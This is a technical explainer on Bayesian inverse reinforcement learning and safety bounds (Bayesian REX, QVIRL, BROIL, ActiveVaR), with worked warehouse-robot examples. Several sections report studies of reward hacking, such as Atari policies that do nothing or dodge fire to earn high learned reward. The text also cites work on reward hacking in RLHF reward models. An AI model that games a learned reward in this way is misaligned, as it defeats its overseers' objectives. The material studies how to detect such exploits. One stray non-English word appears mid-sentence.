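*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to sample rewards for Atari games. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) replaces the inner loop with the ranked demonstrations of T-REX, so the computer only has to check how well each candidate reward explains the ranking.

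The remaining problem is sampling a neural network with many thousands of weights. Bayesian REX avoids this by training the network once and then freezing every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each screen into 64 numbers, which serve as the features φ(s). The reward is again a weighted sum **w**·φ(s), so the random walk has to explore only 64 weights.

The features have to contain whatever the true reward depends on, and a dozen ranked recordings are too few to ensure this. The researchers therefore trained the network on several other tasks along with the ranking. From the 64 numbers, it had to

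- reconstruct the screen
- work out which action the player took between two screens
- predict the features of the next screens
- estimate how many steps separate two screens from the same recording.

None of these tasks needs labels from a person. Training on the ranking alone also worked, and gave better policies in some games, but training on the other tasks alone failed badly in Beam Rider and Enduro.

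With the features frozen, each step of the random walk takes very little computation. The computer adds up the features over each recording once and stores the totals. With 12 recordings, checking a new set of weights then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications to get the predicted totals, plus the comparisons between them. A laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes without its graphics processor. With standard Bayesian IRL, a single sample took more than ten hours on a graphics processor, so 100,000 would take over a century. The five minutes exclude training the features, which needs a graphics processor but happens only once per game.

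To evaluate a policy, the computer runs it 100 times and averages the feature totals. Multiplying these averages by each sampled set of weights gives the policy's predicted return under each sampled reward. The computer then sorts these returns and reports the one at the 5% mark, which the true return should exceed with 95% probability.

This is a lower bound on return, whereas Brown and Niekum's is an upper bound on loss. Calculating the loss would require finding the best possible return under each sampled reward, which would bring back the inner loop. The two bounds can depend on opposite ends of the posterior. At the second warehouse, the return for crossing the wet cell is −(5d + w). At the 5% mark, the return is −1.95 and w is 0.7625, but crossing is the better route there and loses nothing. The loss is largest near w = 1, where the return from crossing is highest. The hospital or the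 warehouse can use a bound on return to compare two policies, but not to find out how much better the robot could have done.

Learning from rankings can also produce worse policies on small tasks. Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with standard Bayesian IRL on 100 random 6-by-6 grids. With ten or more recordings, ranked random runs were about as informative as the same number of optimal demonstrations. With only two, the average policy loss was 1.78 for Bayesian REX and 0.04 for Bayesian IRL, because two ranked recordings provide just one comparison. When only optimal demonstrations were available, they had to be ranked above random runs for Bayesian REX, and its loss levelled off at 0.034, while Bayesian IRL's reached 0.006.

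### Policies that exploit the learned reward

A useful bound should reveal when a policy earns a high predicted return without doing the task. In many Atari games, a learned reward function gives the agent some reward for each step it survives, so the researchers tested a policy that does nothing, which scored zero in every game. They compared it with four policies, A to D, taken from successive stages of ordinary training on the true score. The table shows the best of these four, policy D.

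| Game | Policy D: average predicted return | Policy D: 5% bound | Doing nothing: average predicted return | Doing nothing: 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 192.9 | 245.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

In Beam Rider, choosing a policy by average predicted return alone would have favored the one that does nothing. That policy lasted 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, and its average predicted return was only about 0.001 per step. Some of the sampled rewards instead gave a small penalty per step, which added up to a huge negative total, so using the 5% bound ruled the policy out.

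The bound worked less well in Breakout. A policy that did nothing, and so never released the ball, had a bound of 1.0, which was below policy D's but above policy A's, even though policy A scored points. The bound is also low for unfamiliar behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. A policy trained on the most probable reward from Bayesian REX scored 401, about ten times as much as policy D, but had a bound of −370. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about the upper rows of bricks.

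In Seaquest, the bound failed completely. It ranked a policy that did nothing far above every policy that played the game, because nearly all the sampled reward functions contained the same error.

Adding more rankings corrected the bounds in both games. In Breakout, the researchers added one recording of the high-scoring policy, ranked best, and one of doing nothing, ranked worst, and the bounds became 289 and −13.5 respectively. In Seaquest, adding one recording of 3,000 steps of inactivity lowered the bound for doing nothing from 842.5 to −578. Doing nothing is an easy exploit to think of, but somebody has to suspect an exploit before they can record it.

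The researchers found a subtler exploit in Beam Rider, in which the player's ship moves left and right between two lines of fire and survives for a long time. Over the first 2,000 steps, this policy had a bound of 10.2, below the 19.5 of a policy trained on the true score. A policy trained on Bayesian REX's own reward had a bound of 38.1, even though it scored 649 and the policy trained on the true score scored 2,135. A policy trained to do well under a learned reward also tends to do well under similar rewards from the same posterior, so the bound is a weaker check on that policy than on one from another source.

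The researchers also compared Bayesian REX with two common ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. The first, an ensemble of five T-REX networks, gave the do-nothing policy a bound below those of policies A to D in all five games, including Seaquest, but in three of them it also put policy D below policy A. The second, dropout, switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the output changes. It gave the do-nothing policy a higher bound than policies A to D in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. None of the three methods was reliable in every game.

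### Ranking human play

Brown and colleagues then tested the bounds on recordings of a person. One of the researchers played Beam Rider in four ways: playing well, playing badly, seeking out enemy fire, and pretending to play while avoiding hitting anything. The pretend play is a good test because a reward that has only learned to value movement and shooting would score it like real play.

| Style of play in Beam Rider | Score | Average predicted return | 5% bound |
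|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1,092 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Bad | 396 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Pretending | 176 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Seeking enemy fire | 0 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

The order is right, and the reward wasn't just a count of steps, because all the recordings had the same length. In Enduro, the bounds also ranked good driving highest and ramming other cars lowest. But even the good driver's bound was −113, so the absolute numbers mean little.

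Length did distort the bounds in Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier without shooting scored nothing but had a bound of 39.0, while one who shot only the aliens in two of the columns scored 315 and had a bound of 25.9. The first player's bound was higher because hiding had kept that player alive for longer. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each recording, the three highest-scoring styles of play had the highest bounds, although the second and third were in the wrong order. An engineer can make this correction when all the recordings are of similar tasks, but it would be wrong in the warehouse, where the company cares partly about the number of cells crossed.

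### Newer ways to get a posterior

Bayesian REX's posterior covers only the last layer of the network. If the frozen features leave out something that matters, every sampled reward leaves it out too, and the bound can't account for the omission. Zhou and Biyik's *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces Preference EKF, which tracks uncertainty within a different low-dimensional subspace of the network's parameters. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate and its uncertainty as each new measurement arrives. The measurements here are people's comparisons, so the posterior is up to date when the computer chooses what to ask next.

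*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to Bayesian REX. It applies to reward models for training language models, treating the last layer's weights as uncertain and allowing for randomness in the features.

Both methods learn from comparisons, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gets a posterior from ordinary demonstrations, without rankings or the inner loop. Its method, QVIRL, uses IQ-Learn's shortcut of getting the reward from Q-values by subtraction. IQ-Learn finds a single Q-function, while QVIRL trains a network to give a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value of each action in each state, and a measure of how strongly any two Q-values are correlated.

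The correlations matter because the reward is a difference between Q-values:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max Q*(s′,a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose both terms on the right have a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, the reward has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If they have a correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.45. A method that ignored the correlation would greatly overstate the doubt about the reward. The maximum of several uncertain numbers has no simple distribution, so QVIRL approximates it with a normal distribution, taking the actions two at a time.

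Bajgar and colleagues checked the results on 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells, each with five short demonstrations. These tasks are small enough for ValueWalk, a slower method that samples the true posterior. They also tested AVRIL, the fast method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021. In the table, a random policy has a return of 0 and the best policy has a return of 100. The last row uses the Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), which here is the average return under the worst 10% of rewards in ValueWalk's posterior.

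| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| True return, policy trained on the average reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| CVaR, policy trained on the average reward | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
| CVaR, policy trained to raise the CVaR | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time, and QVIRL's intervals did. AVRIL's were much too narrow because AVRIL ties its rewards to a single estimate of the Q-function, ignoring most of the uncertainty about the best policy. A safety bound calculated from AVRIL's posterior would often be too optimistic.

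When Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL to train policies to do well in the worst 10% of cases, the CVaR rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and stayed below ValueWalk's 62.1. They take this as a sign that QVIRL describes the tail of the posterior less accurately than its centre. That is a drawback for anyone who wants a Value-at-Risk bound, which depends entirely on the tail.

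QVIRL can also learn good policies directly from Atari screens. With 20 demonstrations, its policies scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to IQ-Learn's 20.0 and 740, and it predicted unseen expert actions much better than IQ-Learn did. These results don't test a bound on how badly a given policy could do.

QVIRL's posterior could supply such a bound, and it would limit the loss rather than the return. Under any one sampled Q-function, the loss of a policy π equals

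E[Σ γᵗ (max Q*(s_t,a) − Q*(s_t,a_t))],

where the maximum is over the actions a and the average is over runs of π. In words, it is the discounted total of how far each action falls short of the best one available. At the second warehouse, a robot that wrongly crosses the wet cell makes one bad choice, and the total is the same w − 10d as before. The computer would need only some recorded runs of the policy and a set of sampled Q-functions, with no further reinforcement learning.

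The bound would still depend on the Q-values in the states the policy visits. Bajgar and colleagues note that QVIRL learns the posterior only where it has data, and they recommend adding runs by someone other than the expert. A potentially unsafe policy is likely to visit states the expert never visited, so the company would have to include that policy's own runs in the training data before relying on the result.

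## When the safety bound is wrong

A bound calculated from a posterior holds only if the assumptions behind the posterior hold. The warehouse company has assumed how reliable the worker is, what kind of mistakes the worker makes, which features of a route matter, and that a reward can express everything the worker cares about. None of these assumptions comes from the recordings, and an engineer can check the recordings for signs of error in only some of them.

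### Overrating the demonstrator

Brown repeated the random-grid test of the VaR bound with a demonstrator who took the best action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. A random action is sometimes the best one, so the demonstrator made roughly 15 mistakes in 100 steps. With the rationality parameter β between 1 and 10, the bounds rarely fell below the true policy loss and were still tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. With β = 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss.

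This follows from the Boltzmann model. Suppose that under some reward a random move loses 0.5 of return. At β = 5, that move is 12 times less probable than the best one. At β = 50, it is about 70 billion times less probable, so a single such mistake in the demonstrations nearly rules out that reward. The mistakes lose almost no return under the rewards that remain plausible, and bad policies look harmless under those rewards too.

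A β of 50 is within the range of earlier studies, which had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations. Brown used 100 when the demonstrator was perfect. Higher values also gave tighter bounds, so choosing β by how reassuring the bound looked would have been a mistake.

The company can't check its bound against a known reward, as Brown could. If the true penalties are d = 0.02 for a dry cell and w = 0.98 for a wet one, and the worker's true β is 1, the worker takes the dry route on 86% of trips at the first site. An engineer who assumes β = 2 would infer from that rate that w is about 0.865. At the second site, crossing the wet cell is better for any w below 0.909, so after 1,000 trips the engineer's 95% VaR bound on the loss from crossing is zero. The true loss is 0.78, and the robot incurs 3.6 times the penalty of the best route.

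Recordings from the second site would reveal the error, but recordings from the first would not, because both explanations fit the 86% exactly. The engineer's model predicts that the worker will make the detour at the second site on 27% of trips, and the worker actually makes it on 69%, so 20 trips would usually be enough to notice the difference.

We can также estimate β from the same recordings instead of assuming it. The frequencies from two different choices are enough to solve for both w and β, and here they recover w = 0.98 and β = 1. This works only if the worker is equally reliable at both sites and follows the Boltzmann model.

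### Mistakes that follow a pattern

The Boltzmann model treats every mistake as random. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how inference goes wrong when a person's behaviour has another explanation, such as fewer options than the observer thinks, different information, or a plan that extends beyond the recording. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an observer who assumes they knew will infer that they wanted a walk.

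In the warehouse, the worker might drive through a thin film of water without seeing it. If the engineer assumes the worker never makes mistakes, that one trip implies that w is below 3d. Under that assumption, crossing the wet cell at the second site is certainly the better route, and the bound on its loss is zero. The engineer could clear this up by asking the worker, but not by studying the recording.

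Steinhardt and Evans give a longer example in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns a reward that the observer has to infer. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice puts it off until the last day, as people often do with things they care about.

The researchers compared two models. The first assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise, and estimated the level of noise along with the reward. After Alice had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. When she finished on the ninth day, its estimate of the reward jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it could fit the whole sequence only by treating all of it as noise. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency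 to give extra weight to immediate drawbacks, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

Estimating the noise helped the engineer in the warehouse example, but it doesn't help when the model assumes the wrong kind of mistake. The noise estimate absorbs the pattern, and the observer learns nothing about the reward. The sudden jump on day nine is a visible warning. If the recording had stopped on day six, the observer would have been confident in a wrong answer and had no warning of the error.

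Good predictions are not a reliable check either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which the person enjoys boring jobs predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets some details wrong could easily score lower.

The recordings can't determine how rich a model of human error should be, which makes it difficult to fix the problem by using a richer one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both a person's reward and how the person acts on it from one set of behaviour, even by preferring the simplest combined explanation. For example, a warehouse worker who always takes the dry route may dislike water and choose well,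 may love water and always choose the worst option, or may have no preferences and a fixed habit of driving on dry floor. All three explanations predict the recordings perfectly, and the absurd ones are no more complicated than the sensible one.

The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity for a single choice between routes, because reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Engineers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive. This assumption about people is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data.

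### How far a small error can spread

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how much error the three most common models of a demonstrator can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. Maximum causal entropy, the third model in the table, describes a demonstrator who gives up some reward for more varied behaviour.

| Assumed model | Errors that still leave the best policy correct | Errors that still leave the ranking of all policies correct |
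|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator favours the best action in every state | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on variety |

Brown's demonstrator acted randomly 20% of the time but still favoured the best action in every state, so with unlimited data the Boltzmann model would have yielded the right policy. A correct loss bound also requires estimating how much worse the other policies are.

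The warehouse example is consistent with the tolerance for a wrong β, because the theorem allows the reward to be any size and the example does not. When the reward can be any size, halving every penalty exactly cancels a doubled β. The rule that d + w = 1 forbids this, so doubling β changed the ratio between the penalties, and with it the robot's decision. Without the rule, recordings of enough different choices would give the right ranking of policies, but every loss would come out at half its true size. Dividing the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one, as Trinh, Chen and Brown do, removes that error too.

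Errors in the discount factor γ or the transition probabilities are more serious, because none of the three models tolerates them. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that however small the error in either, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can reach 0.5. They measured this distance after removing differences due to shaping or scale, so that 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the reverse. In 2022, they had expected that values close to the true ones would at least give a reward close to the true one.

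Potential shaping is the cause. Suppose the worker discounts at 0.91, the engineer assumes 0.90, and the potential Φ is −1,000 on wet cells and 0 elsewhere. Adding 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change the best policy at 0.90, so the engineer has no evidence against these terms. At 0.91 the terms no longer cancel, which leaves a bonus of (0.90 − 0.91) × (−1,000) = 10 for every step that ends on a wet cell.

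The same applies to transition probabilities. If the engineer thinks the wheels slip into a puddle on 10% of moves, a reward of +100 for staying dry and −900 for slipping averages zero and is undetectable. If they really slip on 11% of moves, the reward averages −10.

These theorems show that the recordings can't rule out such a reward, not that an algorithm will return one. A reward made of two penalties can't include a potential of −1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their results, provided the true reward is still allowed.

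They also prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, almost identical behaviour can come from rewards with nearly opposite rankings. The simplest case is a worker who barely cares whether a trip crosses dry floor or water. A slight preference for dry floor might produce 50.1% dry trips and a slight preference for water 49.9%, and no realistic number of recordings would distinguish the two. This is less serious for a loss bound, because someone who barely cares loses little either way.

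### Assumptions that settle the reward

Economists have faced the same problem for decades, and they usually respond by adding assumptions until only one reward fits. In their August 2026 review, Rawat and Rust describe a common assumption, that in every state the person has some option whose reward is known. If γ and the transition probabilities are also known, the frequencies of the other choices determine the remaining rewards. A study of serialised fiction used quitting as this option, since a reader who quits receives no further reward or cost.

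The warehouse equivalent might be a button that hands the trip over to a porter at a known penalty. The company could use how often the worker pressed it in each cell to put every other penalty on a fixed scale. But if the worker also found it embarrassing to ask for help, the true penalty for pressing the button would be higher than the company thought, and all the estimated penalties would be wrong.

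This would not show up as a poor fit to the behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the share of times the person takes it. For a worker who takes the dry route on 80% of trips, the rewards are −0.22 for the dry route and −1.61 for the wet one. Rewards set this way reproduce the behaviour perfectly in any task, but they generally differ from the true rewards.

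The more convincing test is to change the surroundings and see whether the predictions still hold. Rawat and Rust cite two studies that estimated preferences from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. The company's check at the second site is a small version of this test.

Progress on modelling human error has been slower. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who can't optimise perfectly. One exception assumes that attention takes effort and estimates how much, along with the reward. Brown discusses a 2019 method that learns a demonstrator's biases from data. It needs a lot of training on tasks with known rewards, and it can still perform no better than the Boltzmann model, even when the demonstrator plans very differently from how that model assumes.

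### Hazards that no feature describes

Suppose two routes each cross 10 dry cells, but one twice passes a blind doorway where people step out without looking. By the worker's standards, each pass carries a penalty of 5, so the route past the doorway is worse by 10. The robot's features count only dry and wet cells, so **w**·μ(π) is the same for both routes whatever the weights. Both routes therefore get the same bound, no matter how many recordings the company collects or how carefully the worker avoids the doorway.

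In Brown's driving simulator, the state recorded whether the car was tailgating, but the reward had no feature for it. A car that tailgated without touching other cars would therefore have received the same safety bound as one that kept its distance in the same lanes.

A missing feature sometimes shows up as a strange pattern of mistakes. If the worker regularly drives 12 dry cells to avoid the doorway when 10 would do, no positive penalty for dry cells can make the longer route more probable. These detours would cluster around one door, whereas random mistakes would be scattered across the building. An engineer who lowered β to fit the detours would lose this evidence of a missing feature.

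The dangerous case is when another feature can explain the worker's caution. If the doorway is next to the puddle, avoiding one means avoiding the other, and the method will attribute the caution to the water. The learned reward will then fit the recordings well. But at a site with a blind doorway and a dry floor, the robot will drive straight past the doorway, and the bound on its loss will still be low.

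### Limits that no reward can express

Some of the things people care about are limits rather than penalties. Suppose the robot can take either of two aisles, A and B. Each runs past an office, so to share out the noise, the company allows the robot to use each aisle on at most half of its trips. The only policy that respects both limits is to split the trips evenly.

No reward can enforce these limits. If either A or B has the higher reward, always using that one is optimal and breaks a limit. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including always using A. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that for some tasks like this, every reward IRL could return has an optimal policy that breaks a limit. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a task with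 limits may require randomising.

The loss bound doesn't reveal the problem. If the worker splits 1,000 trips evenly between the aisles and β = 1, the posterior concentrates on nearly equal rewards. The 95% VaR bound for a robot that always uses A is then about 0.10 per trip, and more recordings push it towards zero. The bound is correct about the reward, since the worker has no preference between the aisles, but it doesn't account for the limit.

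Replacing the limit with a penalty works only under special conditions. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that it can work if the penalty is the right size and the robot also earns a suitable bonus for varying its behaviour. But they warn that the resulting reward may not carry over to new surroundings or new limits.

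For example, suppose that the robot may use A on at most 50% of trips and B without limit, that A is worth 1 more than B because it is shorter, and that the bonus makes the robot follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1. Without a penalty, the robot would use A on 73% of trips. A penalty of 1 reduces this to 50%. In a building where A is worth 2 more than B, the same penalty leaves the robot using A on 73% of trips, which is above the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without a bonus, a single penalty may not work even for two demonstrators who share a limit but have different rewards.

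### Learning the limits as well

The alternative is to infer limits from the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The computer finds the best policy under the limits inferred so far and compares it with the demonstrations. It adds a limit where the policy goes but the expert never went, and repeats the process until the policy matches the expert. If the robot's only goal were to cross as few cells as possible, it would first try the 6-cell route through the water. The computer would then infer from the worker's 10-cell route that wet cells are forbidden.

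That conclusion depends on already knowing the goal. A ban on wet cells and a penalty of 4d both explain the recording, but at the second site the ban requires the detour and the penalty favours crossing. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of rewards and limits can explain the same demonstrations, and that most methods avoid this by assuming the reward is known. Those methods don't help anyone who turned to IRL because they couldn't write down the reward.

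A hard limit applies to every run, while a soft limit applies only to the average. A soft limit on collisions would permit an occasional very bad trip as long as most trips had no collisions.

Lindner and colleagues' own method needs no rewards. It averages the feature counts of each of several demonstrators who respect the same limits, then allows the robot any policy whose counts are a weighted average of theirs. Suppose one worker's trips average 14 cells and 0.1 passes by the blind doorway, and another's average 10 cells and 0.5 passes. A robot that averages 12 cells and 0.3 passes is halfway between them, so if both workers kept within a limit on the average number of passes, the robot does too.

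The demonstrators must be safe but don't have to be skilled, and Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. In their grid and driving tests, IRL-based methods often learned unsafe policies. But the guarantee fails if a demonstrator was careless, or if the limit depends on something the features don't record. The bound can also be too restrictive, because it excludes a robot that averages 0.6 passes even if the company would have allowed it.

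A more recent method, SafeQIL, gives the robot more freedom but offers weaker guarantees. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assume that the task reward is known and the limits are not. They train a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to be among those the expert visited. In unfamiliar states, the robot receives a penalty instead of the task reward, and the method discourages it from valuing an action there more highly than the expert's action in the nearest familiar state. This is meant to stop the robot from taking high-reward shortcuts through unfamiliar states, while still letting it return to familiar ones if it strays.

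Earlier methods often judged a whole trip by whether every step looked familiar, which could make the robot too cautious. SafeQIL judges each step separately. However, its theorem about unfamiliar states assumes that the classifier gives a definite yes or no on whether each state is safe, and Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the theorem's inequality may not hold when the classifier gives a probability. The company would also get no explicit list of limits for the safety officer to read and correct, only a robot that tends to stay where the worker has been.

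## Acting cautiously and asking for more demonstrations

The warehouse company's 95% VaR bound for crossing the wet cell at the second site is a loss of 0.86. If that loss is too high, the company can choose a policy that hedges against the uncertain penalty, ask the worker for another recording, or forbid certain behaviour regardless of the learned reward.

### Choosing a policy that hedges

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced a method called BROIL, which looks for the policy with the highest value of

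λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR.

The method computes both terms from the posterior over rewards. With α = 0.95, the CVaR is the policy's average return under the worst 5% of sampled rewards. The method ignores risk at λ = 1 and optimizes only for the worst cases at λ = 0.

Using the VaR instead would ignore how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are. Finding the policy with the best VaR is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The CVaR version is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard software solves such programs quickly.

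To get a linear program, BROIL searches over u(s,a), the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s on average, instead of searching over policies directly. The return under a sampled reward Rᵢ is then the weighted sum Σ Rᵢ(s,a)u(s,a). The constraints make the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states:

Σ_a u(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) u(s′,a′),

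where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The CVaR looks harder to handle, because a change of policy can change which rewards are the worst 5%. But it also equals the largest value, over all numbers σ, of

σ − (1/(1−α)) × average of max(0, σ − returnᵢ).

Only returns below the cut-off σ reduce the total. Replacing each maximum with an extra variable that must be at least 0 and at least σ − returnᵢ keeps the program linear. Dividing u(s,a) by the sum of u over all actions in state s gives the probability of taking action a in that state. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

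The first experiment had no demonstrations, only a prior over costs. A factory machine goes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the operator can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the cost is occasionally very high, especially for an old machine. The best policy never replaced anything with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it replaced parts some of the time in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Policies for intermediate values of λ had a slightly lower average return but a much better CVaR.

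The other experiment used a grid of white and red cells and one demonstration that stayed on white cells. The demonstration didn't show how bad red cells are, or whether a robot starting in the top right corner should take a shortcut through them. With λ = 1, BROIL took the shortcut. Surprisingly, it also cut through a red cell with λ = 0, because white cells might carry a penalty too, in which case a long detour would be the worst outcome.

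This changed when BROIL measured returns relative to the demonstrator, by subtracting the demonstrator's return under each sampled reward before calculating the average and the CVaR. With λ = 0, the robot avoided red cells completely, and it took more shortcuts as λ rose.

We can see why at the second warehouse site. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.75 and 1, and we use the worker's recorded trip across 10 dry cells as the baseline.

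| | Always cross | Always go around | Go around on 6 of every 11 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −1.50 | −1.88 | −1.70 |
| CVaR of the return | −1.98 | −3.66 | −2.89 |
| Average return minus the worker's | −0.25 | −0.63 | −0.45 |
| CVaR of the return minus the worker's | −0.96 | −1.22 | −0.45 |

If the robot is judged by its own return, it should cross the water for every value of λ. Both routes do worst when dry cells have a high penalty, and the detour has more dry cells. But a high dry-cell penalty also lowers the return of the worker's 10-cell trip. If the robot is judged by its return relative to the worker's, crossing does worst when water has a high penalty. Mixing the routes in the proportion shown does 0.45 worse than the worker for every w, and by this measure it is the best policy for any λ below about 0.71.

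BROIL had a better average and CVaR than two older methods on the coloured grid. This is weak evidence in its favour, because BROIL directly optimises these two numbers and the researchers calculated them from the same posterior. Brown and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's idea of cautious behaviour. The linear program also needs a limited set of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removes these requirements by improving the policy in small steps.

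Hedging limits the loss at the second site but does not remove it, because one of the two routes is wrong and the robot takes it on about half its trips.

### Asking where a mistake could lose the most

The company can resolve the doubt by asking the worker. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the VaR to decide what to ask. Their method, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

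1. The computer samples rewards from the posterior and finds the best policy for the most probable one.
2. For each possible starting state, it calculates the 95% VaR of that policy's loss.
3. It asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest VaR and updates the posterior.
4. It repeats this until the highest VaR is below a chosen limit.

At the first warehouse site, the dry route is best for every remaining value of w, so the VaR there is zero. The VaR of crossing at the second site is 0.86, so the computer requests a trip there. If the worker never errs, one trip is enough to show whether w exceeds 10d, because the worker goes around if it does and crosses if it doesn't. The robot can then copy the better route with zero loss, even though the exact penalty is still unknown. Picking sites at random would take two requests on average to get the same answer.

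Demonstrations leave more doubt when the worker sometimes makes mistakes. With β = 1 and the posterior from the earlier table, one recorded detour at the second site raises the probability that the detour is right from 28.6% to about 56%. The 95% VaR of the loss from going around is still about 1.9, so the computer would keep asking for more demonstrations.

An older method, from Lopes and colleagues (2009), requests demonstrations in states where the demonstrator's choice of action is most uncertain. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple case where this wastes a request. In one state, an action is worth either 5 or 7 and the alternative is worth 1, so the learner already knows what to do. In another, each of two actions is worth 2 or 3, and the learner doesn't know which is better. With β =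 2, the uncertainty score is 1.00 for the first state and only 0.86 for the second, because the score also includes uncertainty about how often the demonstrator will make a mistake.

ActiveVaR has its own weakness, which Bajgar and colleagues also illustrate. Suppose there are two junctions and the first always leads to the second. A wrong turn loses 4 at the first and 20 at the second. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 22 starting from the first junction and 20 starting from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If trips start equally often at each, the answer reduces the average loss only from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas querying the second junction would have reduced it to 1. This matters only when the demonstrator answers with a single action, since a whole trip from the first junction would pass through both.

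In tests on 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than either Lopes and colleagues' method or random requests. Its advantage over random requests was much larger when only a few starting cells were informative. In one such layout, random requests needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

Brown and colleagues also tested requests in which the robot performs a short run and the person marks the good and bad parts. The ARC method, which calculates how much each answer would reveal about the reward, learned more per request than ActiveVaR. However, ARC took 866 seconds to choose each request, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. That is about 86,000 times as long, although Brown and colleagues put the difference at three orders of magnitude in their conclusion.

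In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated 5, 10 or 20 steps of safe driving. With more steps, the requests shifted to rarer situations that the recordings had missed. This shows that the requests were sensible, but the simulator had no true reward with which to measure how much the answers helped.

In a table-setting test, a robot had to learn to put a vase in the centre of a table without hitting other objects, or a spoon in a bowl among six distracting objects. It considered 50 random arrangements of the table and asked for a demonstration on the one where its placement might be furthest from the right spot. Over 100 trials, this gave smaller errors than random requests, and the VaR bound stayed above the actual worst error. Simulated users gave the demonstrations, and the researchers then checked the learned rewards on a real robot.

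### Newer ways to choose a request

Drivers and robot operators may find it easier to demonstrate a whole trip than to label isolated moments. A 2023 method by Kweon and colleagues collects demonstrations of the trips whose actions are likely to be hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. Every move there is equally useless, which makes the demonstrator's choice completely unpredictable, so the method kept collecting demonstrations from the jail indefinitely.

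*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes requesting the demonstration expected to reveal the most about the reward. A later paper by Bajgar and colleagues adds PAC-EIG, which requests demonstrations to learn whether the robot's current action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. Both approaches learned the best policy in the jail grid within 10 requests in all 16 runs.

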